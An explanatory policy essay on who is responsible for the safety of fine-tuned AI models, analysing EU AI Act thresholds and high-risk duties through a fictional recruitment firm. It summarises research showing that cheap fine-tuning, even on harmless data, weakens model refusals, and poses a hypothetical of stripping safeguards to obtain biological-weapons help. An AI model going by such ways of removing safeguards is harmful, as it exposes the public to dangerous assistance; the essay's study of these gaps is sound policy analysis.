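# Who is responsible for the safety of a fine-tuned AI model

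## Who fine-tunes models, and what a safety duty is

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a smaller set of data to adapt it to a task, field or style. A hospital might fine-tune a general chat model on medical notes, and a law firm might fine-tune one on contracts. Before releasing a model, its developer usually trains it to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Fine-tuning can make the model less likely to refuse such requests, even when nobody intends this and the new data contain nothing harmful. The organization that fine-tuned the model then has one that behaves differently from the one the original developer tested. Laws, licences and published guidance differ on what that organization has to do about it.

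### The chain from developer to user

The upstream developer is the organization that trained the original model, such as Meta for the Llama models or OpenAI for GPT. A fine-tuner changes that model to produce a derivative model. A deployer makes professional use of a system built on the derivative model, and a user types requests into the system or reads its output.

Real chains also include suppliers of computing power and data, hubs from which developers download models, and app stores that distribute finished products, as Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) describe in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. They use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another organization's model or only builds software around it. Fine-tuning is a narrower activity, but a common one. When they wrote, the model hub Hugging Face alone reportedly held over 900,000 models, many of them apparently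 modified versions of others.

One organization can occupy several links at once. For example, a fictional recruitment firm of twelve people downloads a chat model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). The upstream developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The firm collects 20 million tokens of its clients' recruitment correspondence and trains the model on them in three passes. It sells the result as a tool that ranks job applicants and writes to them.

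The firm is therefore both the fine-tuner and the application developer. Its clients, the employers, are the deployers, and their recruiters are the users. The applicants are outside this chain and have no contract with anyone in it, though they are the people a bad ranking or an abusive letter would hurt.

### Who holds the weights

The recruitment firm works with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. After the download the firm has its own copy. The upstream developer cannot watch what the firm does with it and cannot take it back. As Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* points out, a developer that has released its weights can no longer shut down the systems that others build from them. (Partnership on AI is a non-profit body that brings together technology companies, academics and civil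 society groups.)

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads data to a provider's servers, and the provider runs the training and usually keeps the resulting weights. The customer can reach the new model only through an API, a connection that carries requests in and answers out. The provider can therefore screen the data, test the result, monitor use and cut off access. The customer sees little of this. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini through the company's web interface, which did not reveal the training method. Each run cost $17 to $38. The fine-tuned model fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original, whereas both open-weight models in the study fulfilled more after fine-tuning. The training log also recorded a safety evaluation. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had built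 safeguards into the service, but they could not see which ones or how they worked.

Control of the weights also determines who can repair a model. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that needs the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model. The method finds the pattern of activity in the original model that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and triggers a refusal, then writes that pattern back into the fine-tuned model's weights without further training. The recruitment firm has both sets of weights and could try this. A customer of a hosted service could not, and would have to rely on the provider or put filters around the model.

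### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Training on harmless data can reduce a model's refusals. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023 and summarized the work in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Ten harmful training examples, costing under $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer most harmful prompts. Popular datasets with nothing harmful in them also weakened its refusals, though by less. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) still found the effect in an open-weight Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the same size as the recruitment firm's model. It answered 1.5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 7.6% after five passes over school maths problems, and 28.5% after five passes over examples of database queries. This happens partly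 because ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the answers in the new data more probable, and nothing in that objective protects refusals. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that the size of the change, and sometimes its direction, depends on the model, the data and the test.

The fine-tuner may not know that any of this has happened. Fraser and colleagues think that most well-intentioned developers are "likely unaware" of it. They tested models and did not survey developers, but their judgment is plausible because the usual checks would not reveal the loss. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, longer training generally improved performance on the new task while refusals got worse, so a firm that measured only how well its tool ranked applicants would see the improvement and miss the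 damage. The upstream developer knows how it trained the original model but cannot foresee every change that others will make to it. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, conclude that the fine-tuner is typically best placed to measure or repair the damage, because the damage is in the model it deploys, not the one the upstream developer released. They work for a company that publishes software for such repairs, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but it is hard to dispute for open-weight models because often nobody else has a copy of the changed model to test.

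### Six duties and their sources

"Responsible for safety" can mean several different things, and a law or licence that imposes one duty may leave out the rest.

| Duty | What a fine-tuner does | At the recruitment firm |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Measures how the changed model behaves, ideally against the original | Sends both models the same harmful requests, plus some that a recruiter might make |
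| Reduce risk | Restores lost refusals or adds filters | Blocks requests to mark applicants down for their age or ethnicity |
| Document | Records the original model, the new data, the training settings and the test results | Extends the original's model card, the page that describes its training, tests and limits |
| Inform | Tells customers about limits; registers with an authority where the law requires it | Tells clients which tests it ran and which it skipped |
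| Report incidents | Tells the authority or the upstream developer when something goes wrong after release | Reports a batch of abusive letters to applicants |
| Pay for harm | Compensates the people the model injured | Compensates an applicant whom the tool unlawfully rejected |

Most of the other duties depend on testing, because a firm cannot repair, record or disclose a loss of safety that it never measured. None of these duties has to be as demanding for a fine-tuner as for the company that built the model. Williams and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuner could add to the upstream developer's documentation instead of writing its own. The fine-tuner could also show that its changes stay within the upstream developer's safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given setting. This is possible only if the upstream developer wrote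 a safety case and shared it.

People disagree about how to divide the duties along the chain. Partnership on AI drew up fifteen measures from a workshop in April 2024 and named the actors who should take each one. Fine-tuners, which it calls model adapters, are primary actors for only one measure, use-specific safeguards. For safety evaluations, the original provider is the primary actor and the fine-tuner supports it. This is awkward given the evidence on refusals, because the provider evaluates the model before the fine-tuner changes it. The recruitment firm would have more duties than a company that only fine-tunes, because it also develops the application. Application developers are primary actors for monitoring misuse and for running a channel for reporting incidents.

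Safety duties can come from statute, contract or voluntary guidance, and the source determines who can enforce them. A statute binds everyone who fits its definitions, and a regulator or a court can act on it. A fine-tuner outside those definitions owes nothing under that statute, however its model behaves. A contract binds only the parties to it. For fine-tuners, the relevant contracts are the licence that comes with downloaded weights and the terms of service of a hosted provider. Typically only the rightsholder or its agent can enforce a licence, so an applicant who receives an abusive letter from the recruitment tool usually cannot enforce the licence's ban on harassment. Contracts can also leave downstream firms to bear losses, and Williams and colleagues note that upstream developers disclaim liability for downstream modifications. Voluntary guidance binds nobody, although a court may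 consult it when deciding what a careful firm would have done.

The duty to pay for harm comes mainly from liability law, which is part statute and part court decisions. Liability law can cover risks that no legislator thought to list. But it applies only after someone is harmed, and the injured person generally has to link the harm to something the defendant did, which may be difficult in cases of fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of concrete harm by downstream developers "surprisingly scarce", and suggest that one reason may be the difficulty of proving that a modification caused the harm.

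### Training compute

A legislator who wants to regulate some fine-tuners and spare the rest needs a way to tell them apart. One candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers, and the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Some fine-tuning methods freeze most of the original weights and train a small added set. These methods need somewhat fewer operations, so the formula overestimates their computation.

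For the original model in the example, the estimate is 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The recruitment firm's three passes over 20 million tokens count as 60 million tokens, which gives 6 × 8 billion × 60 million, or about 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP. This adds 0.0004%, or one part in 250,000, to the original training compute. The number of parameters cancels out of that ratio, so anyone can calculate it from the two token counts alone.

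Williams and colleagues say that a good criterion for selecting fine-tuners should be easy to measure, hard to game, not too inclusive, and a good proxy for risk. Compute is easy to measure, but it looks like a poor proxy for lost refusals. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on a set of school maths problems, and after five passes the share of harmful requests it answered had risen from 1.5% to 7.6%. Those passes amounted to roughly 20 million tokens, a third of what the recruitment firm used, based on the token counts that Vishnubhotla and colleagues give for the same problems.

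## The EU rule for modified general-purpose models

The European Union nevertheless regulates fine-tuners based on training compute. Its general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The duties in that chapter fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when the fine-tuner becomes the new model's provider.

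The conditions come instead from section 3.2 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission is the EU's executive body, and it alone enforces this chapter, through its AI Office. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, so a fine-tuner that ignores them risks enforcement action.

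The current version dates from 18 July 2025, according to the European Commission's download page, which lists no later edition. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update, dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. The first date looks like a typo for 18 July 2025, and the update mentions no change to the compute thresholds.

### The test and the one-third line

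A developer that changes a general-purpose model, which the Commission calls a downstream modifier, becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. The Commission modelled this rule on EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type.

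A fine-tuner cannot easily measure whether a change is significant, so the Commission added an "indicative criterion". The modifier counts as a provider if:

compute used for the modification > 1/3 × compute used to train the original model

The Commission expects a model changed with that much compute to differ significantly from the original. Authorities, and companies that build on the model, may then need to know what changed. The new data will probably be extensive enough to raise copyright questions. If the original model carried systemic risk, its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change that risk. These reasons justify regulating large modifications, but they do not explain why the threshold is a third rather than a tenth, and Section 3.2 cites no measurements to support that choice.

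Upstream developers do not always disclose their training compute. A fine-tuner that does not know the figure and cannot estimate it uses a substitute threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, because the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Most models in each class took more compute to train than the class minimum, so the substitute is usually stricter than the threshold based on actual compute. A fine-tuner close to the substitute would therefore benefit from finding out how much compute the original model took to train.

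The compute a fine-tuner must count depends on the original model. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the fine-tuner counts the operations that directly contribute to updating the weights. For a model with systemic risk, the fine-tuner also counts compute used for work such as generating private synthetic training data, including discarded samples. Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) do not count, so a fine-tuner can do any amount of testing to check that the model still refuses harmful requests without moving closer to the threshold. The Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30%.

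The threshold is relative because larger models need more compute for the same change. Training on a given amount of text takes fifty times as many operations for a model with 400 billion parameters as for one with 8 billion. Under a fixed threshold of 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a fine-tuner could train the smaller model on 5 trillion tokens but the larger one on only 100 billion. Under the relative threshold, a fine-tuner can use up to a third as many tokens as the original developer did, whatever the model's size. The Commission wanted to treat models of all sizes equally and avoid discouraging work on small ones.

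Because the threshold depends on the original training compute, if an upstream developer trains its model on twice as many tokens, others can do twice as much fine-tuning before they become providers. The Commission gives no reason to think that it takes twice as much fine-tuning to change such a model by the same amount. Section 3.2 also has no rule for successive fine-tuners. If five companies in a row each add a fifth of the original training compute, the final model has had twice as much training as the original, yet on a plain reading none of the five has crossed the threshold.

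### The line in numbers

The model that the recruitment firm fine-tuned took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train and writes text, so it meets the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model. Its training compute is about a fourteenth of the level at which systemic risk is presumed. The threshold for a modification is a third of the original model's training compute, which here is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The firm's fine-tuning took about 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 83,000 times less. To reach the threshold, the firm would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, equivalent to 250,000 passes through its 20 million tokens of correspondence.

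A fictional software company downloads the same model and trains it on another 7.5 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers to update its knowledge. That takes 6 × 8 billion × 7.5 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is half the original training compute. This exceeds the threshold, and would still exceed it if the true figure were 30% lower.

| Case | Original training (FLOP) | Line (FLOP) | Modification (FLOP) | Result |
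|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment firm | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^18 | About 83,000 times below |
| Recruitment firm, if it could not find out or estimate the original compute | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^18 | About 12,000 times below |
| Recruitment firm's data on a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^20 | About 83,000 times below |
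| Software company | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 1.5 times the line |

The European Commission deliberately set this threshold high. In its FAQ on the guidelines, it says that the vast majority of developers should be able to build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden, and that most fine-tuning will stay below the threshold. The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, but describes it as primarily forward-looking because more modifiers may become providers as they use more compute.

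The recruitment firm could still become a provider, however little training it does. Some developers may release a model outside the EU and clearly exclude its distribution and use inside the EU. If a company then builds that model into a product and sells the product in the EU, the European Commission treats that company as the provider of the model. The firm would then seem to owe documentation for the whole model, much of which it could not write because it did not do the original training. A small fine-tuner should probably check for such an exclusion before it works out how many FLOP its training used.

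### Who modifies a hosted model

In hosted fine-tuning, either the customer or the provider could count as the one that modified the model. A footnote in the guidelines leaves this to case-by-case assessment. It adds that control of the weights may be an important factor, and gives fine-tuning through an API as the example.

The answer matters because the Commission treats anything the original provider does to its model after the main training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. Throughout that lifecycle, the provider has to keep its documentation up to date and, if the model carries systemic risk, keep assessing and reducing that risk. If a customer fine-tunes a GPT model on OpenAI's servers and this counts as OpenAI's modification, OpenAI's duties would seem to extend to the customer's version, and the one-third threshold would not apply. If it counts as the customer's modification,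 the threshold applies, and the customer will almost always fall below it.

The emphasis on weights favours the first reading when the customer never receives them. But the customer chose the data that caused the change, and the footnote says only that control of the weights "may be" important. The emphasis on weights is less helpful when a cloud company fine-tunes somebody else's open-weight model for a customer, because neither the cloud company nor the customer is the original provider.

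### What a modifier above the line owes

Article 53 of the Act sets out the basic duties of a provider, and Article 54 adds one for providers outside the EU. Recital 109, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, limits a modifier's duties to the modification. The software company would therefore not have to reconstruct how the upstream developer trained the original model.

| Duty | What the software company has to cover |
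|---|---|
| Technical documentation, for the AI Office and national authorities on request | Its own training run, including its testing process and results |
| Information for companies that build the model into their systems | What it changed, including the new sources of training data |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | The 7.5 trillion tokens it added |
| A public summary of the training content | The same 7.5 trillion tokens |
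| An authorised representative in the EU (Article 54) | Only if the company is based outside the EU |

The company could avoid some of these obligations through the open-source exemption. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, publish the weights and basic information about the model, and do not charge for it are exempt from both kinds of documentation and from appointing a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

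None of the duties in the table requires the company to restore lost refusals. Of the six duties a fine-tuner might have, Article 53 covers documenting and informing. The company must record the tests it ran and their results, but it could satisfy Article 53 by handing over an honest record showing that its model refuses almost nothing. Becoming a provider therefore does less for safety than the word suggests, at least for an ordinary model.

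A modifier has far more obligations if the original model carries systemic risk. If it exceeds the threshold, it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission within two weeks. The notification includes the compute estimate to two significant figures and the method used to calculate it. It can be due before training ends, because a company planning a run of this size knows roughly how much compute it will use. The modifier may argue that its model is an exception and carries no systemic risk, but it cannot use its safeguards as evidence, because the Commission holds that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to control.

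Article 55 then applies, adding duties that Article 53 leaves out. The modifier has to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and other cyber threats. It is unclear whether these duties cover the whole model or only the modification. The Commission applies the limit in recital 109 to the Article 53 duties but does not repeat it for Article 55. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, describes a modifier as a provider only in relation to its modifications. Limiting the duties to the modification may not save much work in practice, because a modifier cannot test a modification separately from the model.

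Few companies could reach this threshold. Even the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is more than four times the compute used to train the recruitment firm's original model. A company with that much compute could train a capable model of its own.

The 10^25 figure may change, and the substitute threshold would change with it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April the Commission had still not committed to an update, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. A higher threshold would take some of those models out of the systemic-risk class, and Article 55 would then not apply to their providers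 or to anyone who modified them.

### Lost refusals below the line

None of these duties apply to the recruitment firm, because it is not a provider of a general-purpose model, regardless of how its fine-tuned model behaves. It may have duties as the provider of an AI system that ranks job applicants, but those come from a different part of the Act.

The Commission admits that training compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and it does not claim that compute is a proxy for the loss of safeguards. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, training on school maths problems weakened refusals. Five passes over those problems would use about 250,000 times less compute than the threshold requires for the firm's model. The ten harmful examples that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals would use far less still. Lowering the threshold to a tenth or a hundredth of the original model's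 training compute would catch more companies with large datasets but still miss these cases.

The Commission's reasons for the threshold make more sense as reasons about whether the original documentation still describes the model. A company that trains a model on trillions of new tokens has created a model that the documentation no longer describes. Below the threshold, the Commission assumes that the documentation is still good enough. This is often true for the model's general knowledge, but an afternoon of training can make the documentation wrong about what the model refuses to do.

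Below the threshold for becoming a provider, it is also hard to find anyone who has to correct the documentation. The upstream developer must keep its own documents up to date, but they only have to cover development done by it or on its behalf. The fine-tuner has no duties under Article 53 because it is not a provider. Suppose the recruitment firm sold its fine-tuned model to another software business instead of building a product around it. The buyer could read the upstream developer's account of the original model, including any test results for refusals, but nobody would have a duty under this chapter to warn the buyer that those results were out of date.

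Upstream developers have more responsibility when a model has systemic risk. The Commission argues that they cannot reasonably foresee the effects of a modification above the threshold. By implication, they can foresee at least some effects of smaller modifications, and should consider them when they assess and reduce risk under Article 55. Researchers have reported since 2023 that cheap fine-tuning removes refusals, so a developer that releases the weights of a systemic-risk model would struggle to argue that it could not foresee this. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out measures that these developers can use to show that they meet Article 55. Signatories submit a safety and security framework and a model report to the AI Office, and these documents are a natural place to explain what happens to their safeguards when others fine-tune the model. Developers that do not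 sign have to show by other means that they comply, and the Commission warns that they may face more requests for information.

The developer of the recruitment firm's original model has no such duty. That model was trained with well under 10^25 FLOP, so Article 55 does not apply to it unless the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model. Under this chapter, neither the developer nor the firm has to test how fine-tuning on the recruitment correspondence changed the model's refusals.

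### Whether a small change could still count

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model with systemic risk on a few hundred harmful examples, until the model gives detailed help with biological weapons, and then offers it to customers in the EU. The fine-tuning uses negligible compute, so whether the company becomes a provider depends on how strictly one reads the threshold of one-third of the original model's training compute.

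The guidelines could still cover this company. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes any one of the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third criterion is only indicative, and the Commission insists on assessing each case individually. It also uses an indicative compute threshold to decide which models are general-purpose, and it expressly allows that a model above 10^23 FLOP may fall outside the definition and one below may fall inside.

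The European Commission's FAQ is much less flexible. Under it, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original training compute. The FAQ calls the 10^23 figure "not an absolute rule" but doesn't qualify the one-third threshold in the same way. A third Commission page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, places the duties on those who make "significant modifications" and gives no number.

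The guidelines also contain an argument against the flexible reading. The Commission classifies a model by the risk it poses regardless of its safeguards, so a provider cannot avoid classification by pointing to them. By that logic, the original model already carried the biological-weapons risk, and the company that removed the safeguards did not add to it. But this argument goes too far, because it implies that removing safeguards never adds risk.

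Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risk, and safeguards are one of the main ways to do this. If safeguards reduce the risk, then removing them increases it.

The flexible reading fits the guidelines better, since a rigid compute threshold would make the test of significance redundant. But it gives companies less legal certainty, which the Commission published the guidelines partly to provide. A fine-tuner can calculate compute before it starts but may learn only afterwards, if it tests at all, that its model has lost its safeguards. The Court of Justice may eventually have to choose between the two readings. Even the flexible reading would not cover some people who strip safeguards, because the Act counts a model as available on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads an altered model for no commercial purpose could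 fall outside the rule, however much compute they used.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. The AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models itself and require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but model providers' duties still apply, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

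The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, gives 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, so his date is probably more accurate. He adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

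The article on Mondaq divides the requests into two sets. The first, reportedly sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that by October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It says those replies concerned safety and security, which does not match the division in the Mondaq article. Arab48 also notes that a request does not establish a breach.

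In September, when asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would be a weaker remedy for a fine-tuned open-weight model that others have already downloaded.

The Commission has not named the companies that received requests, so it is impossible to tell whether any of them is a downstream modifier. The requests about training summaries show how the AI Office could enforce the rules against one. A modifier above the threshold must publish a summary of the data it added, even if it releases its model under an open licence, and the AI Office can check whether that summary exists. It is harder to detect that a modified model has stopped refusing harmful prompts, because someone has to test the model.

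Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This grace period covers the model's lifecycle, which excludes changes by other companies. If the software company modified such a model in late 2026, it would apparently have to document its own changes immediately, months before the upstream developer had to document the original.

Although the recruitment firm has no duties under these rules, it has the right to complain to the AI Office if the upstream developer breaks them, for instance by withholding documentation it must provide. The firm has this right because it builds a general-purpose model into its own product. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for such companies. A successful complaint could get the firm better information about the original model, which would give it a baseline if it chose to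 test its own model.

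## A fine-tuned model in a high-risk use under the EU AI Act

The recruitment firm's product combines the fine-tuned model with a screen where recruiters upload applications, instructions that tell the model how to rank them, and a function that writes letters. With those parts added, the model is part of an AI system, and the AI Act has separate rules for systems. The Act's article on scope lists providers of AI systems separately from providers of general-purpose models, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act.

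The one-third criterion determines only who counts as the provider of a modified model. The firm is the provider of its system because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name. It would still be the system's provider if it gave the tool to its clients for free or had done no fine-tuning.

A provider's obligations depend mainly on the system's intended use. Annex III of the Act lists uses that can seriously harm people, including uses in employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. A system intended for a listed use is high-risk unless it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human decision.

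The firm could not rely on that exception. Mayer Brown explains that, under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, a tool that evaluates or recommends a candidate does more than prepare a decision. A tool that only looks for discriminatory wording in a job advert would not be high-risk. According to an article on Mondaq, having a recruiter approve every ranking would not change the classification. The letter-writing function might fall outside the high-risk rules if it were sold alone, but in the firm's tool it is part of the same system as the ranking.

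### Taking over someone else's system

Other companies start from a finished system. Article 25(1), which the Commission's help site reproduces in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, makes a company the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
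- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

An employer that rebrands the recruitment firm's tool would become its provider, although a contract can allocate the provider's duties differently. An employer that fine-tunes the tool on its own hiring records might also become the provider, if the fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification.

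A company can change an AI system's purpose without training the model. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a company that licenses a general chat system and writes a prompt template that makes it rank CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. He finds the outcome less clear when staff in a personnel department use the company's general assistant to summarise and compare CVs, but nobody decided to turn it into a recruitment tool. A low threshold for what counts as a change of purpose would make many ordinary users providers.

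### When retraining is a substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that meets all of these conditions:

- Someone makes the change after the system has gone on the market or into use.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, which is the check of the system against the Act's requirements.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

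This definition does not depend on compute. Training on the firm's 20 million tokens, a negligible amount under the rule for models, could meet it if the training made the tool less accurate for some group of applicants. The first round of fine-tuning does not count, because the firm changed a model before any high-risk system existed, but the next round might.

Schnurr considers a similar case in which a retailer's personnel department regularly retrains a screening system on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but the system's performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. He leaves open whether this is a substantial modification, because the answer depends largely on what the initial assessment anticipated. He lists fine-tuning on different data and replacing guardrails among the changes that can alter a system's risks.

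The firm could therefore specify in its assessment that it will retrain the model twice a year on new correspondence, and set limits within which accuracy and differences between groups must stay. Retraining within those limits would then probably not be a substantial modification. The firm could also set a limit on the share of harmful requests the model answers. It would have to run the tests after every round of retraining to know whether the model had stayed within the limits.

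A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. This works well for a machine with a new motor, but it is harder to apply to fine-tuning, whose effect on refusals is hard to predict. The firm could not assume that refusals were unaffected just because it had trained the model on letters.

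Official guidance does not yet settle when retraining stops being routine. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk. In June 2026, according to Schnurr, the AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain. He wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, and suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a large one. The one-third criterion for models has no such check. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or gave input to the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared, though he says the views are his own.

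### What the recruitment firm has to do

As the provider of a high-risk system, the firm has these main duties:

1. Risk management (Article 9). The firm identifies foreseeable risks to applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It reduces them and tests the tool against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand.
2. Data governance (Article 10). It checks that its data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and looks for biases. The correspondence deserves particular care, because it may reflect years of unfair hiring decisions.
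3. Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV). It describes how it built the tool, including which pre-trained model it used and how it changed it.
4. Accuracy and robustness (Article 15). It brings the tool to an appropriate level of both, states the accuracy in the instructions for use, and protects the tool against manipulation.
5. Human oversight (Article 14). It designs the tool so that a recruiter can understand a ranking, question it and overrule it.
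6. Conformity assessment (Article 43). It checks the tool against the requirements and declares that it conforms. It then affixes the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains.
7. Monitoring after sale (Articles 72 and 73). It collects information on how the tool performs at its clients and reports serious incidents to the authorities.

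It also needs event logs, instructions for its clients and a quality management system. Together, these requirements cover every safety duty in the first section's table except paying for harm, which falls under liability law. A company that crossed the one-third threshold with an ordinary model would only have to document the model and provide information about it.

The firm carries out the conformity assessment itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, according to a recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. So nobody outside the firm has to read the file or test the tool before it goes on sale. Companies that follow official technical standards are presumed to comply, but in May 2026 three of these standards were public drafts and most of the rest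 were still in preparation, according to Data Protection Report.

### Where the damage from fine-tuning belongs in the file

Responsibility for a loss of accuracy is the easiest to assign. Under Articles 9 and 15, the firm has to choose its metrics, test the tool and record the results. Annex IV also requires dated and signed test reports. If fine-tuning made the tool worse at ranking, those reports should show it, and the firm would probably have noticed anyway because ranking is what its clients pay for.

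The file should cover bias in several places. Article 10 covers bias in the data, and Annex IV requires the firm to describe accuracy for the specific groups on which it intends to use the tool. To compare results by ethnicity or disability, the firm may need sensitive personal data about applicants. A new Article 4a allows this only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The firm must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

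The requirements are harder to apply to refusals, because none of them mentions refusals. Suppose a recruiter asks the tool to mark down everyone over fifty, and the fine-tuned model complies where the original refused. This is foreseeable misuse in the field for which the firm sells the tool, and it threatens a fundamental right, so the firm has to identify the risk under Article 9, test for it and reduce it. The firm could not satisfy the Act just by recording that the model follows such requests, as a model provider could under Article 53.

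A recruiter might ask the model for bomb-making instructions. Under the Act, foreseeable misuse is misuse that can result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. The firm could argue that nobody buys a recruitment tool for this purpose, and an authority could reply that people type many kinds of requests into a chat window. The firm's argument seems more likely to succeed if the tool accepts only applications and job descriptions, and the authority's if it has an open text box. A firm could therefore assemble a respectable file without testing its model on the standard harmful requests that researchers use.

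The Act also does not require a comparison with the original model. The firm must show that the finished tool meets its thresholds, so the file will record the tool's performance but may not show whether fine-tuning lowered it. If fine-tuning made the tool answer five times as many harmful requests, the file would include only the new figure, and only if the firm tested for it. The firm's own threshold would determine whether that figure was acceptable.

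### What the upstream developer must hand over

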